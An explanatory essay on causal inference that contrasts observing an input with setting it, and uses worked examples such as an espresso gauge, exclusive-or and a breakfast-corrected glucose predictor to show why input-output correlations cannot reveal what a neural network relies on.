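# Why correlations between inputs and outputs cannot show what a neural network relies on

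## The difference between observing a value and setting it

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what happens if someone changes one thing in a system and leaves the rest alone. It starts by distinguishing between observing that a quantity has some value and setting the quantity to that value. Two quantities correlate when they tend to rise and fall together, so that knowing one helps to predict the other. A correlation can be strong even if changing either quantity would not affect the other. Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples to turn inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries in a medical record, into an output, such as a label or a risk score. People who want to know which inputs a network relies on often look for inputs that correlate with its output. But reliance depends on what would happen to the output if the input changed,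 and correlations do not show that.

Huszár (2018), in *ML beyond Curve Fitting*, explains causal inference to machine-learning researchers using the example of an espresso machine with a gauge that shows the pressure in its boiler. Reading the gauge gives a good estimate of the pressure, but pushing the needle up by hand does not change the pressure.

Some made-up numbers help. Suppose the pressure is high half the time and low the other half, and the gauge is right nine times out of ten. A hundred glances at random moments would then come out like this:

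| | Pressure high | Pressure low |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge reads high | 45 | 5 |
| Gauge reads low | 5 | 45 |

The gauge reads high on 50 occasions, and the pressure is high on 45 of those, so p(high | reads high) = 45/50 = 0.9, where the bar means "given that". Suppose someone pushes the needle to "high" on a hundred other occasions. The pressure will be high on about 50 of them, as it would have been anyway, so p(high | do(reads high)) = 0.5. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" to mark a value that someone has set from outside.

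The observational conditional, p(y|x), is the distribution of y (its possible values and their probabilities) among cases where we observe x at a given value. The interventional distribution, p(y|do(x)), is the distribution of y when someone sets x to that value from outside and everything else runs as before. Huszár stresses that p(y|do(x)) is also an ordinary conditional distribution, but for the data one would collect in an experiment where the experimenter controls x. For a forecast or a diagnosis, p(y|x) is the right quantity, and most machine learning estimates it. Someone who wants to choose x, as a doctor chooses a treatment, needs p(y|do(x)).

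Observing a value and setting it sometimes give the same result. When the boiler's pressure is high, the gauge reads high 45 times out of 50. If someone forces the pressure high by turning up the heat, the gauge will still read high with the same probability, 0.9, because the pressure affects the gauge's reading.

A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but neither affects the other. Falling air pressure causes both, so holding the needle up will not prevent the storm.

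Suppose one switch controls two lamps, A and B. A light meter faces lamp A, and a screen hides lamp B from it. Someone who records lamp B and the meter for a month finds that the meter shows light whenever B is on and dark whenever B is off. Then they unscrew lamp B, and the reading does not change. If they unscrew lamp A instead, it falls to zero. The lamps were always on or off together until someone unscrewed a bulb, so no analysis of the records could have shown which lamp the meter was facing.

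### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of such a system, with an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. The espresso machine needs one arrow:

pressure → gauge

The barometer needs two, and the lamps three:

needle ← air pressure → storm

lamp B ← switch → lamp A → meter

The arrows may not form a loop, since nothing can be its own cause. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of the field's main frameworks, explains that leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, namely that there is no direct effect. Here, the absence of an arrow from lamp B to the meter means that lamp B is assumed not to light the meter.

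Air pressure in the weather example and the switch in the lamp example are confounders, which are common causes that make two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. In *If correlation doesn't imply causation, then what does?*, an essay on Pearl's methods, Nielsen recalls that tobacco companies and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that the link between smoking and lung cancer might be due to a hidden factor, perhaps a gene, that made people both want to smoke and develop the disease. If they had been right, p(cancer | smoking) would still have been high, but forcing someone to smoke would not have changed their risk of cancer.

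A collider is a variable that two others both affect, so two arrows meet at it. It behaves in the opposite way to a confounder, because its two causes can be unrelated overall but become correlated among cases where the collider has a particular value. In an example from Forney and Mueller's *Causal Inference in AI Education* (2022), two roommates each flip a fair coin, and a bell rings if the coins match. Neither result predicts the other, but someone who hears the bell and learns that the first coin came up heads knows that the second did too. The way people collect data can have the same effect. Nielsen repeats Pearl's example of a music school that admits students who have either high grades or exceptional musical talent. Among its students, grades and talent will tend to be negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated among applicants, because a student with poor grades must have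 been admitted for talent.

In a causal graph, do(x) means deleting every arrow that runs into x, fixing x at the chosen value, and leaving all the other arrows and what they do unchanged. Holding a boiler gauge's needle in place with a finger deletes the arrow from the boiler to the needle, which is the only connection between the two. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a player rolls two dice and announces only their sum and their difference. If we observe a sum of 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is certain to be 0. Now suppose we set the announced sum to 2 whatever the dice show. This deletes the arrows from the dice to the announced sum but doesn't change how the dice roll, so the difference is 0 with probability 1/6.

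The assumption that everything else carries on as before is substantial, and it can be false. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that change how patients behave, or how they report their symptoms, in ways that the graph leaves out. When a doctor assigns such a treatment, deleting an arrow from the graph doesn't capture everything that changes.

### Calculating the effect of setting from data about seeing

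The direct way to find p(y|do(x)) is to set x, preferably at random, and observe y. This is often too expensive or unethical. If we know the causal graph, we can sometimes calculate p(y|do(x)) from observations alone.

The trouble comes from back-door paths. A back-door path is a route from x to y, along arrows in either direction, that begins with an arrow into x. The route from the barometer needle up to the air pressure and down to the storm is one. Such a path can carry a correlation that has nothing to do with any effect of x. Back-door adjustment removes it by finding a variable z (or several) that blocks every such path, comparing like with like at each value of z, and then averaging over how common each value is in the whole population:

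p(y|do(x)) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z)

The sign Σ_z means "add up over all values of z". The formula follows from deleting arrows. With a confounder z, the probability of any combination of x, y and z is p(z) × p(x|z) × p(y|x, z). The middle factor describes how x normally gets its value. Setting x removes that factor, and adding up over z gives the formula. Wang and colleagues trace the calculation to 1840s epidemiology, where it was called direct standardization.

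It helps to put the observational conditional in the same form:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z|x)

Observing x and setting x both lead to an average of the output over z, and the two averages differ only in how they weight the values of z. Observing x changes the probabilities of those values, so the weights are p(z|x). Setting x provides no information about z, so the weights remain p(z).

The figures in this version of the barometer example are invented. Air pressure falls on 30 days in 100. The needle drops on 27 of those days and, because the instrument is imperfect, on 7 of the other 70. A storm comes on 80% of the days when pressure falls and on 10% of the rest, whatever the needle does. Of the 34 days on which the needle drops, 27 are days of falling pressure, or about 79%. So p(storm | needle drops) = 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.21, or about 0.66. If a person pushes the needle down, the weights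 go back to 30% and 70%, and p(storm | do(needle drops)) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31, which is the share of all days that have a storm.

By the two formulas, p(y|x) and p(y|do(x)) are equal if x carries no information about z, as when an experimenter chooses x with a coin toss, or if z makes no difference to y once x is fixed. In terms of the graph, they are equal whenever no back-door path from x to y is open. They can also be equal by accident, when the contributions of several paths cancel. For the espresso gauge, no choice of z will make them equal, because the back-door path is a single arrow from the pressure to the gauge, with no variable in between to adjust for.

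Adjustment also requires overlap, which means that the data must contain every combination of values the formula needs. The lamp records have no overlap. To work out the effect of turning lamp B off, one would adjust for the switch, which requires knowing what the meter shows when lamp B is off and the switch is on. That combination never occurred in the month of records, and it first occurs when somebody unscrews the bulb.

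Choosing z takes care, and the data do not determine the right choice. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (Lattimore and Rohde, 2019) gives a table of 850 invented patients, each with one of two treatments, a good or bad outcome, and a third variable Z that is 0 or 1. Overall, treatment 0 looks slightly better, with 56% of its patients doing well against 54% on treatment 1. But within each value of Z, treatment 1 is better, by 50% to 25% when Z = 0 and by 90% to 80% when Z = 1. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

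The same 850 patient records can favor either treatment, depending on what Z measures. Suppose Z records whether the illness was mild before treatment began, and doctors gave treatment 0 mostly to mild cases. Then Z is a confounder, and adjusting for it gives a 64% chance of a good outcome if everyone gets treatment 1 and 44% if everyone gets treatment 0. But suppose Z is a measurement taken after treatment, such as blood pressure, which the treatment changes and which in turn affects the outcome. Adjusting for Z would then hide part of the treatment's effect, so the right figures are the unadjusted ones, 56% for treatment 0 and 54% for treatment 1.

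It is also unsafe to adjust for every available variable. Holding a collider fixed creates a correlation between its causes, so adjusting for one can open a path that was closed. Forney and Mueller draw a graph for an online advertising example in which the viewer's age is a collider between two hidden causes. One of these causes also affects which ad is shown, and the other affects whether the viewer clicks. Comparing viewers of the same age would then introduce a bias that the raw comparison did not have.

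### Three graphs, one table

So far we have taken the graph as given, but we also need a way to find it. Written as probabilities, the entries in the espresso machine table are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. We can call the two variables x and y and ignore what they stand for. At least three different systems would produce exactly these numbers.

In one, x is a fair coin toss and y copies it nine times out of ten. In another, y is the coin toss and x does the copying. In yet another, a hidden z is the coin toss, x always equals z, and y equals z nine times out of ten, with no arrow between x and y at all. Each gives matching values 90% of the time, split evenly between high and low. They disagree about what would happen if someone stepped in:

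| Graph | Chance that y is high after setting x high | Chance that x is high after setting y high |
|---|---|---|
| x → y | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| x ← y | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| x ← z → y | 0.5 | 0.5 |

More data of the same kind would give more precise estimates of the four numbers, but would not help determine which graph is correct. Two interventions, one on each variable, would.

With three or more variables, observations can rule out some graphs. For instance, the roommates' coins are unrelated on their own but related once we take the bell into account. Search procedures use such patterns, but they usually leave the direction of some arrows undecided. Forney and Mueller run one on a four-variable medical example, and it leaves three connections without a direction. They orient one with the result of a randomized trial and another by asking an expert, and these two directions determine the third. Stronger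 assumptions about the mathematical form of each influence can sometimes determine a direction too.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association covers what one can learn by observing, such as how likely y is given that x has a certain value. Intervention covers the results of acting, such as how likely y would be if someone set x to that value. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened in a particular case had x been different, given what did happen. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the last two with a bet from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling tails is no better than calling heads as a policy, so the effect of the choice at the level of intervention is zero. But on that particular toss, calling tails would have won you $10,000. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that,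 for nearly every system, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the levels above it unanswered, and that more data from that level or more computing time would not answer them. The espresso table, for example, gives complete knowledge of the first level but is compatible with three different answers at the second.

### Can ordinary probability do the job?

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Position* that causal questions need only ordinary probability, provided one writes down the probability of everything. Their example is aspirin. People with worse headaches take more of it, and worse headaches last longer. In a survey, a higher dose can therefore go with a longer headache even if aspirin does nothing or helps a little. On this point they agree with Pearl that the simple conditional p(duration | dose) gives the wrong answer about aspirin's effect.

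Their remedy is a single probability model of two groups, the people in the survey and an imagined group to whom somebody assigns doses. They assume that headaches are equally severe in both groups, and that severity and dose determine duration in the same way. The only difference is that dose does not depend on severity in the imagined group. The standard rules of probability then give the effect of assigning a dose, without using "do". Lattimore and Rohde had made much the same proposal in 2019. On their 850 patients, with Z as a confounder, it gives 63% and 44%, almost the same as back-door adjustment.

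This is right as a point about notation. One can do without the do-operator, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues judge the quarrel to be mostly about words. But "everything" now includes a group of people whom nobody has surveyed. The assumptions that connect them to the survey (same severity, same response to the drug) are not in the survey data, and different assumptions would fit those data equally well. The paper warns that the recipe goes wrong if one of the recorded variables is a substance in the body through which aspirin works. Treating that variable as unaffected by the dose, like severity, would remove the drug's main effect in the imagined group. The paper also grants that no test on observed data, even an infinite amount, can identify one graph among several that imply the same pattern of correlations. Lattimore and Rohde likewise call it critical to state one's assumptions about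 what an intervention changes.

The objection changes how we write down the missing information but doesn't supply it. For the espresso machine, writing down the probability of everything means adding a second table for the times when a finger holds the needle. Someone who thinks the gauge only displays the pressure will put 0.5 in that table, while someone who thinks the needle works a valve will put 0.9. The hundred glances fit both values, so we have to push the needle to find out which is right. That may be awkward with a boiler, but anyone who can run a trained neural network can choose its inputs.

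## What it means for a network to rely on an input

Suppose an engineer trains a network to estimate the pressure in a boiler from a gauge and a thermometer. This setup contains two causal systems. In the boiler, heat raises the pressure and the temperature, which change the instrument readings. In the computer, the network calculates an estimate from those readings. The estimate is the network's output, and the actual pressure is the target the engineer trained it to predict. Pushing the gauge's needle up raises the output but does not change the target.

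The system in the computer is easier to study because its causal graph is known. In a feed-forward network, where signals run only from the inputs toward the output, each unit is a variable with arrows to the units that take its value as input. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that the architecture gives the graph and the weights give the function at each node. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also treats a network's computation as its causal graph, but states that it is not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data.

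People who ask for an explanation of a network often leave open which system they mean. Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, separates four questions, which look like this for a network that predicts strokes:

| | About the network | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How does predicted risk vary with patients' blood pressure? | How does the frequency of strokes vary with blood pressure? |
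| Cause | How would the prediction change if someone typed in a different blood pressure? | How would a patient's risk change if they lowered their blood pressure? |

Reliance is the question at the lower left.

### True features and fed-in values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish between the true features of an object and the values that someone feeds to the algorithm. The two normally agree, but they are separate variables:

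gauge in the boiler room → gauge value fed in → output

thermometer in the boiler room → temperature value fed in → output

Setting an input deletes the arrow from the true feature to the value the network receives. This changes neither the boiler room nor the other input value.

This picture leads to a simple formula. Let X_T be the inputs that someone sets, X_rest the remaining inputs, f the function that the network computes, and Y its output. E[Y] means the average of Y. A back-door path from X_T to Y starts by going back to the true features and then wanders through the world. To reach the output it has to pass through X_rest, because only inputs have arrows into the output. Adjusting for X_rest therefore blocks every such path. It is also safe, since setting X_T does not alter X_rest. Back-door adjustment gives

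E[Y|do(x_T)] = Σ E[Y|x_T, x_rest] p(x_rest)

where the sum runs over all values of the remaining inputs. The network computes Y from its inputs and nothing else, so E[Y|x_T, x_rest] is just f(x_T, x_rest), and

E[Y|do(x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

To calculate this, we take a sample of recorded inputs, set x_T to the same value in each, run the network on them and average the outputs. The observational average E[Y|x_T] uses the same function f but weights the remaining inputs by p(x_rest|x_T).

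An invented example shows how much an input's correlation with the output can differ from the network's reliance on it. A network takes readings from a gauge and a thermometer, each coded as 1 for high and 0 for low, and computes 1 + 6 × gauge + 2 × thermometer. Each instrument reads high half the time, and they agree nine times out of ten.

| | Average output when the value is high | When it is low | Difference |
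|---|---|---|---|
| Observing the gauge | 8.8 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Setting the gauge | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Observing the thermometer | 8.4 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Setting the thermometer | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The thermometer appears to matter nearly as much as the gauge when we only observe the inputs and outputs. Setting the input values ourselves recovers the 6 and the 2 in the network's formula.

The derivation does not depend on why the instruments agree. Heat might drive both, or a wire might run from one to the other. Any such causal links are among the true features, upstream of the values fed to the network, and setting an input cuts it off from all of them. The only causal knowledge Janzing and colleagues need is therefore that the inputs cause the output. Zhao (2024), in a talk on *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, makes the same point in the terms of medical statistics.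 The assumption of no hidden confounding, which is hard to defend for a drug, holds automatically for a machine's output. Lack of overlap is also less of an obstacle, because the engineer can run the network on combinations of inputs that never occurred, although its behavior on such off-distribution inputs raises other problems.

The formula dates back to at least 2001, when the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed the partial dependence plot, which draws E[f(x, X_rest)] for each value x of one input. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this expression is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment. Researchers still disagree about whether it is also the right average for dividing credit among inputs (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

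The result covers changes to the values fed into the network, but it can fail for changes to the true features. A puzzle from Zhao illustrates the difference. Let X1 and X2 each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently, and let the output be X2. Overwriting the fed-in X1 never changes the output. The effect of flipping the true X1 depends on how X2 arises in the world. If X1 has no effect on X2, the output stays the same. If the world produces X2 by multiplying X1 by another random sign, flipping X1 also flips X2, and therefore the output. The data look identical in both cases, so predicting the effect of flipping the true X1 requires the causal graph of the world.

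### Some change, the average change, and the change in this case

Reliance can mean three things, in increasing detail. In the basic sense, a network relies on an input if some change to it, with the other inputs held fixed, changes the output. Two runs that differ only in that input and produce different outputs are enough to prove this. Disproving it is harder, because it requires checking all combinations of input values or showing from the weights that no path connects the input to the output.

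The average effect of an input x_i is the difference between E[Y|do(x_i = a)] and E[Y|do(x_i = b)] for two values a and b. It depends on the distribution of the other inputs as well as on the network. If a network multiplies a drug's dose by the patient's age, the dose will have a larger average effect in a nursing home than in a school. The average effect can also be zero because increases in the output in some cases cancel decreases in others.

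The individual effect of changing an input value is the difference it makes to the network's output in one particular case. We measure it by changing that value in the actual input, running the network again and comparing the outputs. This comparison is a counterfactual, the top level of Pearl's hierarchy. It is impossible for a patient, who cannot live through the same week both with and without a drug, but a network can process the same input repeatedly. If the network uses random numbers, each run must use the same ones.

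A network can rely on an input even when changing that input alone doesn't change the output. Suppose an alarm network outputs 1 if the gauge or the thermometer reads high, and 0 otherwise. When both read high, changing either one to low leaves the output at 1, but changing both turns the alarm off. The network therefore relies on both inputs, although neither has an individual effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses this problem, known as overdetermination, and warns that researchers who change one thing at a time will systematically miss causes when another cause is enough to produce the same effect.

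### An early causal attribution method

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, built what they believed to be the first attribution method for neural networks derived from causal principles. They treat the network as a causal graph, collapse the hidden units so that arrows run directly from inputs to outputs, and define the average causal effect of setting input x_i to a value α as

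E[y|do(x_i = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the unweighted average of E[y|do(x_i = α)] as α ranges from the input's lowest value to its highest. If setting the input to different values never changes the average output, the input's score is zero at every value.

Overwriting x_i in every training example and running the network each time would give the interventional average, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues considered this too slow and too noisy for networks with many inputs. They use a Taylor approximation instead, which replaces the network near one point by a simpler function with the same slope and curvature there. The point, μ, is the average input with x_i replaced by α. The approximation is

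E[y|do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H × C)

H is the table of the network's second derivatives at μ, which describe its curvature. C is the table of covariances, which describe how the inputs vary together, with zeros for x_i because it is now fixed. Tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula has no slope terms because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. If the output were the square of another input with mean 3 and variance 4, f(μ) would be 9 and the correction would be 4. Their sum, 13, is the average of the square. On a network that reads handwritten digits, a faster way to compute the correction took 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.04 seconds for the exact calculation.

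The approximation is exact for functions that are at most quadratic, and can be poor for others. It also assumes smooth units, but many networks, including one in the paper's experiments, use units whose response is made of straight segments joined at a bend. Second derivatives are zero along the segments, so the correction misses the bends.

The method takes its means and covariances from the training data, which is valid only if setting one input does not change the distribution of the others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore assume that inputs do not cause one another, although they may share hidden causes. For images, they defend this assumption by pointing out that someone can paint over one patch without changing the pixels next to it. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) still lists the independence of inputs as an assumption,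 which may fail for tabular data.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish true features from the values fed into a network, and this worry applies to the true features. A patient's weight may well affect their blood pressure, but typing a new weight into one field of a form does not change the blood pressure entered in another. For the values fed into a feed-forward network, the assumption that inputs do not affect one another is true by construction. It fails in recurrent networks that use each output as the next input, because earlier inputs then affect later ones. For these networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues rerun every training sequence with the changed value and measure the new means and covariances.

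Researchers tested a method for scoring a network's inputs on a small recurrent network that sorts sequences of numbers into two classes. The first three numbers lie around +1 in one class and around −1 in the other, and the rest are noise. The method gave the third number a score of zero, although that number is as informative as the first two. To check whether the score was an error, the researchers replaced each of the three numbers in turn with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 of the network's classifications, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. They concluded that the network never used the third number.

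The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the network doesn't need the third number when the first two are intact. Replacing even the first number changed only about 0.2% of the classifications, so the numbers evidently back each other up, as in the alarm example. The third might therefore never change the result while the first two are intact, even if the network can use it. Replacing two numbers at once would have distinguished a network that ignores the third from one that uses it as a backup.

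In another experiment, a recurrent network learned to model aircraft landings from NASA flight data. For a flight that had skidded on a slippery runway, the method picked out the plane's acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seconds. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the match with the flight recorder's report as evidence for the method. But the report describes what happened to the aircraft, not what the network used to predict it. A network might predict the skid from something else, and a correct attribution would then have to differ from the report.

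### Reliance and causes in the world

The boiler network relies on the gauge in all three senses, although the gauge does not affect the boiler. A network can predict a cause well from its effect. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied.

In a case from medicine, a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. The program relied on asthma, predicting a lower risk when it was present. Someone who concluded that asthma itself lowered the risk and sent those patients home would have endangered them.

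Even when an input is a real cause of the target, the network may get the direction of its effect wrong. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) simulate a world in which parental income raises school funding, funding raises graduates' salaries, and income slightly lowers salaries if funding stays the same. They train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict salary from income and funding. With funding held fixed, their plot correctly shows the forest's predictions rising with income, although true salaries fall. This is probably because income and funding are so closely correlated in the data that the forest can use one in place of the other.

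Loftus and colleagues also ask how the prediction would change if a family's income rose and school funding rose with it. Answering this requires a causal model of the inputs, which they attach to the network. They prove that an ordinary partial dependence plot shows only the direct effect of changing an input while the others stay the same.

### When a model's effects match the world's

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when one may step from a model to the world. Their measure is the average effect for inputs that are either 0 or 1: set the input to 1 and then to 0 in every record, and average the differences in the output. In general, they stress, this does not reveal real causes. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will show an effect of ice cream. Their main theorem says that an input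 has a non-zero average effect if and only if it is a direct cause of the target, provided that

- the data are faithful to the causal graph, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it and not because effects happen to cancel;
- the model reproduces the true probabilities p(target|inputs) exactly;
- there are no unobserved variables;
- no input is an effect of the target.

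Once all direct causes are known, other variables that precede the target carry no further information about it, so an exact model will not respond to them. If the data recorded how many people went swimming, the model would no longer respond to ice cream sales. The boiler network violates the condition that inputs precede the target, because the gauge reading is an effect of the pressure.

Under the four conditions, a non-zero average effect implies a direct cause, but the theorem is less reliable in the other direction because a direct cause can have an average effect of zero. Suppose the target occurs when exactly one of two causes, A and B, is present. B is present half the time, and A is present in 90% of the cases with B and 30% of those without. Every pair of these three variables is dependent, whether or not the third is held fixed, as faithfulness requires. But changing A from 0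 to 1 raises the output when B is absent and lowers it by the same amount when B is present, so A's average effect is zero even though A is a direct cause.

Those conditions are demanding. If some direct causes are unobserved, an input may show an effect because it influences a hidden cause or results from one, or the effect may be a false alarm. Cheng and colleagues rule out any causal reading if a hidden cause has no observed causes or effects among the inputs. In their simulations with 40 variables, increasing the number of such hidden causes from two to six lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, from 79% to 65%, and the share of true direct causes it recovered from 83% to 70%.

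One of their experiments shows why accuracy is no substitute for the condition of exact probabilities. A logistic regression and a random forest, trained on the same simulated car insurance data, both reached 98.6% accuracy. In the logistic regression, the six inputs with the largest average effects all described damage to the car or theft, which are direct causes of the cost in the simulation. In the random forest, two of the top five described the severity of the accident, which is not a direct cause. High accuracy therefore did not guarantee that a model would rank the direct causes first.

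### Does explanation need the true causal model?

*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) argues that research on explaining AI is in disarray because it neglects its real object, the causal model of the system being explained. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions: two about the data, two about how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal parts work, and two about why the model made a particular decision and what would have changed it. He offers two theorems, that knowing the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions and that it is necessary, because anyone with a different causal model will get at least one of them wrong.

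The necessity theorem follows almost directly from its premises. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. He defends the theorems as an ideal, much as statisticians define the best possible classifier without expecting to build it. That is reasonable, but the ideal concerns the six questions taken together, so it does not follow that each one requires a model of the world.

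Karimi argues in his proof that we need causal information to explain how a network turns inputs into outputs. Without it, he says, we can only estimate p(output|inputs), which hidden confounders or reverse causation might distort. This would be right about the target, the real-world quantity the network predicts. For the network's output, Janzing and colleagues have shown that we need to know only that the inputs cause the output. A hidden confounder can affect a feed-forward network's output only through the inputs, which we can set, and the output does not affect the inputs. Elsewhere in the paper, Karimi says that we need the network's own causal model to answer questions about the network, and a causal model of the world to answer questions about the environment. Read that way, his claim is true, but anyone who has the weights already has the network's causal model.

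His argument is much stronger for people who want to act on an explanation. A rejected loan applicant may hear that more education would have changed the decision. That can be true of the network if every other input is held fixed. But earning a degree takes years and affects the applicant's salary, so the next application will differ in several inputs at once. Good advice requires a causal model of the applicant's life as well as access to the network. Freiesleben adds that advice should improve the applicant's real ability to repay, not just teach them to game the prediction.

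A causal model can also be necessary when the explanation uses concepts that are not inputs. A network that identifies birds receives pixels, so webbed feet can be shown to it only through a choice of pixels. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) points out that the assumption of no hidden confounding fails for such high-level features. For example, birds with webbed feet tend to appear in front of water, so webbed feet can correlate with the output of a network that responds only to water. If nobody has recorded the background, it is a hidden confounder. The paper's method searches the data for causal graphs that allow for hidden common causes, and sorts the features into causes, possible causes and non-causes of the output.

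## Correlation without reliance, and reliance without correlation

A bird classifier that responds only to water can have an output that correlates with webbed feet. The opposite happens too: a network can depend on an input that shows no correlation with its output. Both can occur in a network that merely adds up two inputs,

f = a·x1 + b·x2

where a and b are fixed weights. Suppose someone has standardized the inputs, which means rescaling each one so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) is 1. Their correlation r then has a simple meaning. In cases where x1 is one unit higher, x2 tends to be r units higher.

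Someone who has only records of inputs and outputs can plot the output against x1 and draw the best-fitting straight line. Its slope is

a + b·r

The a comes from x1 itself. The b·r comes from x2, which tends to rise by r when x1 rises by one unit, and which the network multiplies by b. Setting x1 one unit higher and leaving x2 alone changes the output by a. With r = 0.5, the slope and the effect can differ like this:

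| a | b | Slope in the records | Effect of setting x1 one unit higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −4 | −1 | 1 |

A network with weights 0 and 1 ignores x1, yet its output tends to rise with x1. Ordinary training can produce such weights. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) discusses programs that decode brain scans. A voxel, one of the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain, may get a weight of zero if other voxels are enough for the task and the training penalizes large weights. That voxel can still correlate with the decoder's output because it varies with the voxels the decoder uses.

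When x1 rises, x2 tends to rise with it. With weights 1 and −2, their contributions cancel on average, so the output depends on x1 without correlating with it. With weights 1 and −4, the slope is negative, so high values of x1 tend to go with low outputs, even though raising x1 while holding x2 fixed raises the output. If r = 0, the slope equals the effect of x1 whatever the weights are.

### Exclusive-or

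In a network that only adds, the average effect of setting an input shows whether the network relies on it. In other networks even that average can be zero. The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the two bits are independent fair coin flips. The output is 1 half the time whether x1 is 0 or 1, and the same holds for the other bit, so neither correlates with the output. Because the bits are independent, setting x1 gives the same average outputs as observing it, so its average effect is also zero. But flipping either bit changes the output in all four cases, so the reliance shows up only in the effects on individual cases.

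The zeros depend on the coins being fair. If x2 were 1 only 30% of the time, setting x1 to 1 instead of 0 would raise the chance of an output of 1 from 30% to 70%.

A reader can work out the rule from the table by looking at both bits together, but not by looking at one bit at a time. Martin and Haufe (2026) therefore warn in *cc-Shapley* that scoring inputs separately misses information that only a combination of inputs carries.

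### A predictor that corrects for breakfast

Networks trained on ordinary prediction tasks can also rely on an input that doesn't correlate with their output. In an example from Martin and Haufe, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. The measurement follows the rule

glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrate + 40·diabetes + noise

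The diabetes variable is 1 for the 15% of patients who have the disease and 0 for the others. The carbohydrate in the breakfast averages 60 grams and is independent of whether the patient has diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10.

A network receives the glucose and carbohydrate values and estimates the probability of diabetes. Suppose the glucose value is 130. After a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a typical value would be 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. The measured value is about midway, and most patients don't have the disease, so the best estimate is only 0.21. After a breakfast with 30 grams, the typical values would be 97 and 137. Now 130 is much closer to the value for diabetes, and the best estimate is 0.97. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

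output = σ(0.4 × (glucose − 0.4·carbohydrate − 109.3))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

So the predictor relies heavily on carbohydrate. But in the records, carbohydrate and the output are unrelated. The formula subtracts 0.4·carbohydrate from the glucose value, which is what breakfast added to it. This leaves 85 + 40·diabetes + noise, where carbohydrate no longer appears. The outputs therefore have the same distribution whatever the patients ate, and no statistical test that compares only carbohydrate with the output could find a connection. If carbohydrate has a standard deviation of 25, observing it and setting it give these averages:

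| Carbohydrate | Average output among patients who ate this amount | Average output if someone enters this amount for every patient |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The constant 0.15 is an instance of a general rule. The best possible predictor, by the usual measure of squared error, outputs the average of the target among cases with the given inputs, E[target|inputs]. The rule of iterated expectation says that averaging such group averages gives the average of the larger group. For any input x1, it follows that

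E[output|x1] = E[target|x1]

Diabetes is equally common at every level of carbohydrate, so the average output must be the same at every level too. In general, as a network gets closer to the best predictor, the correlations between its inputs and its output get closer to the correlations between those inputs and the target. Anyone could calculate the correlations with the target from the data, without the network.

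### The dispute over suppressors

Statisticians call an input like carbohydrate a suppressor because it is unrelated to the target but helps a model by removing noise from another input. Glucose is a collider here, like the bell in the two-coin example. Given a high glucose reading, diabetes is less likely if the person ate a large breakfast, because the breakfast explains the reading.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues raised the problem for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). They mention a surgeon who needs to know where in the brain a function originates to decide where to remove tissue. A decoder's weights could mislead the surgeon, because a voxel that carries no information about the function may get a large weight for canceling noise in other voxels. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models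 in neuroimaging* (2015) extends the argument to nonlinear decoders.

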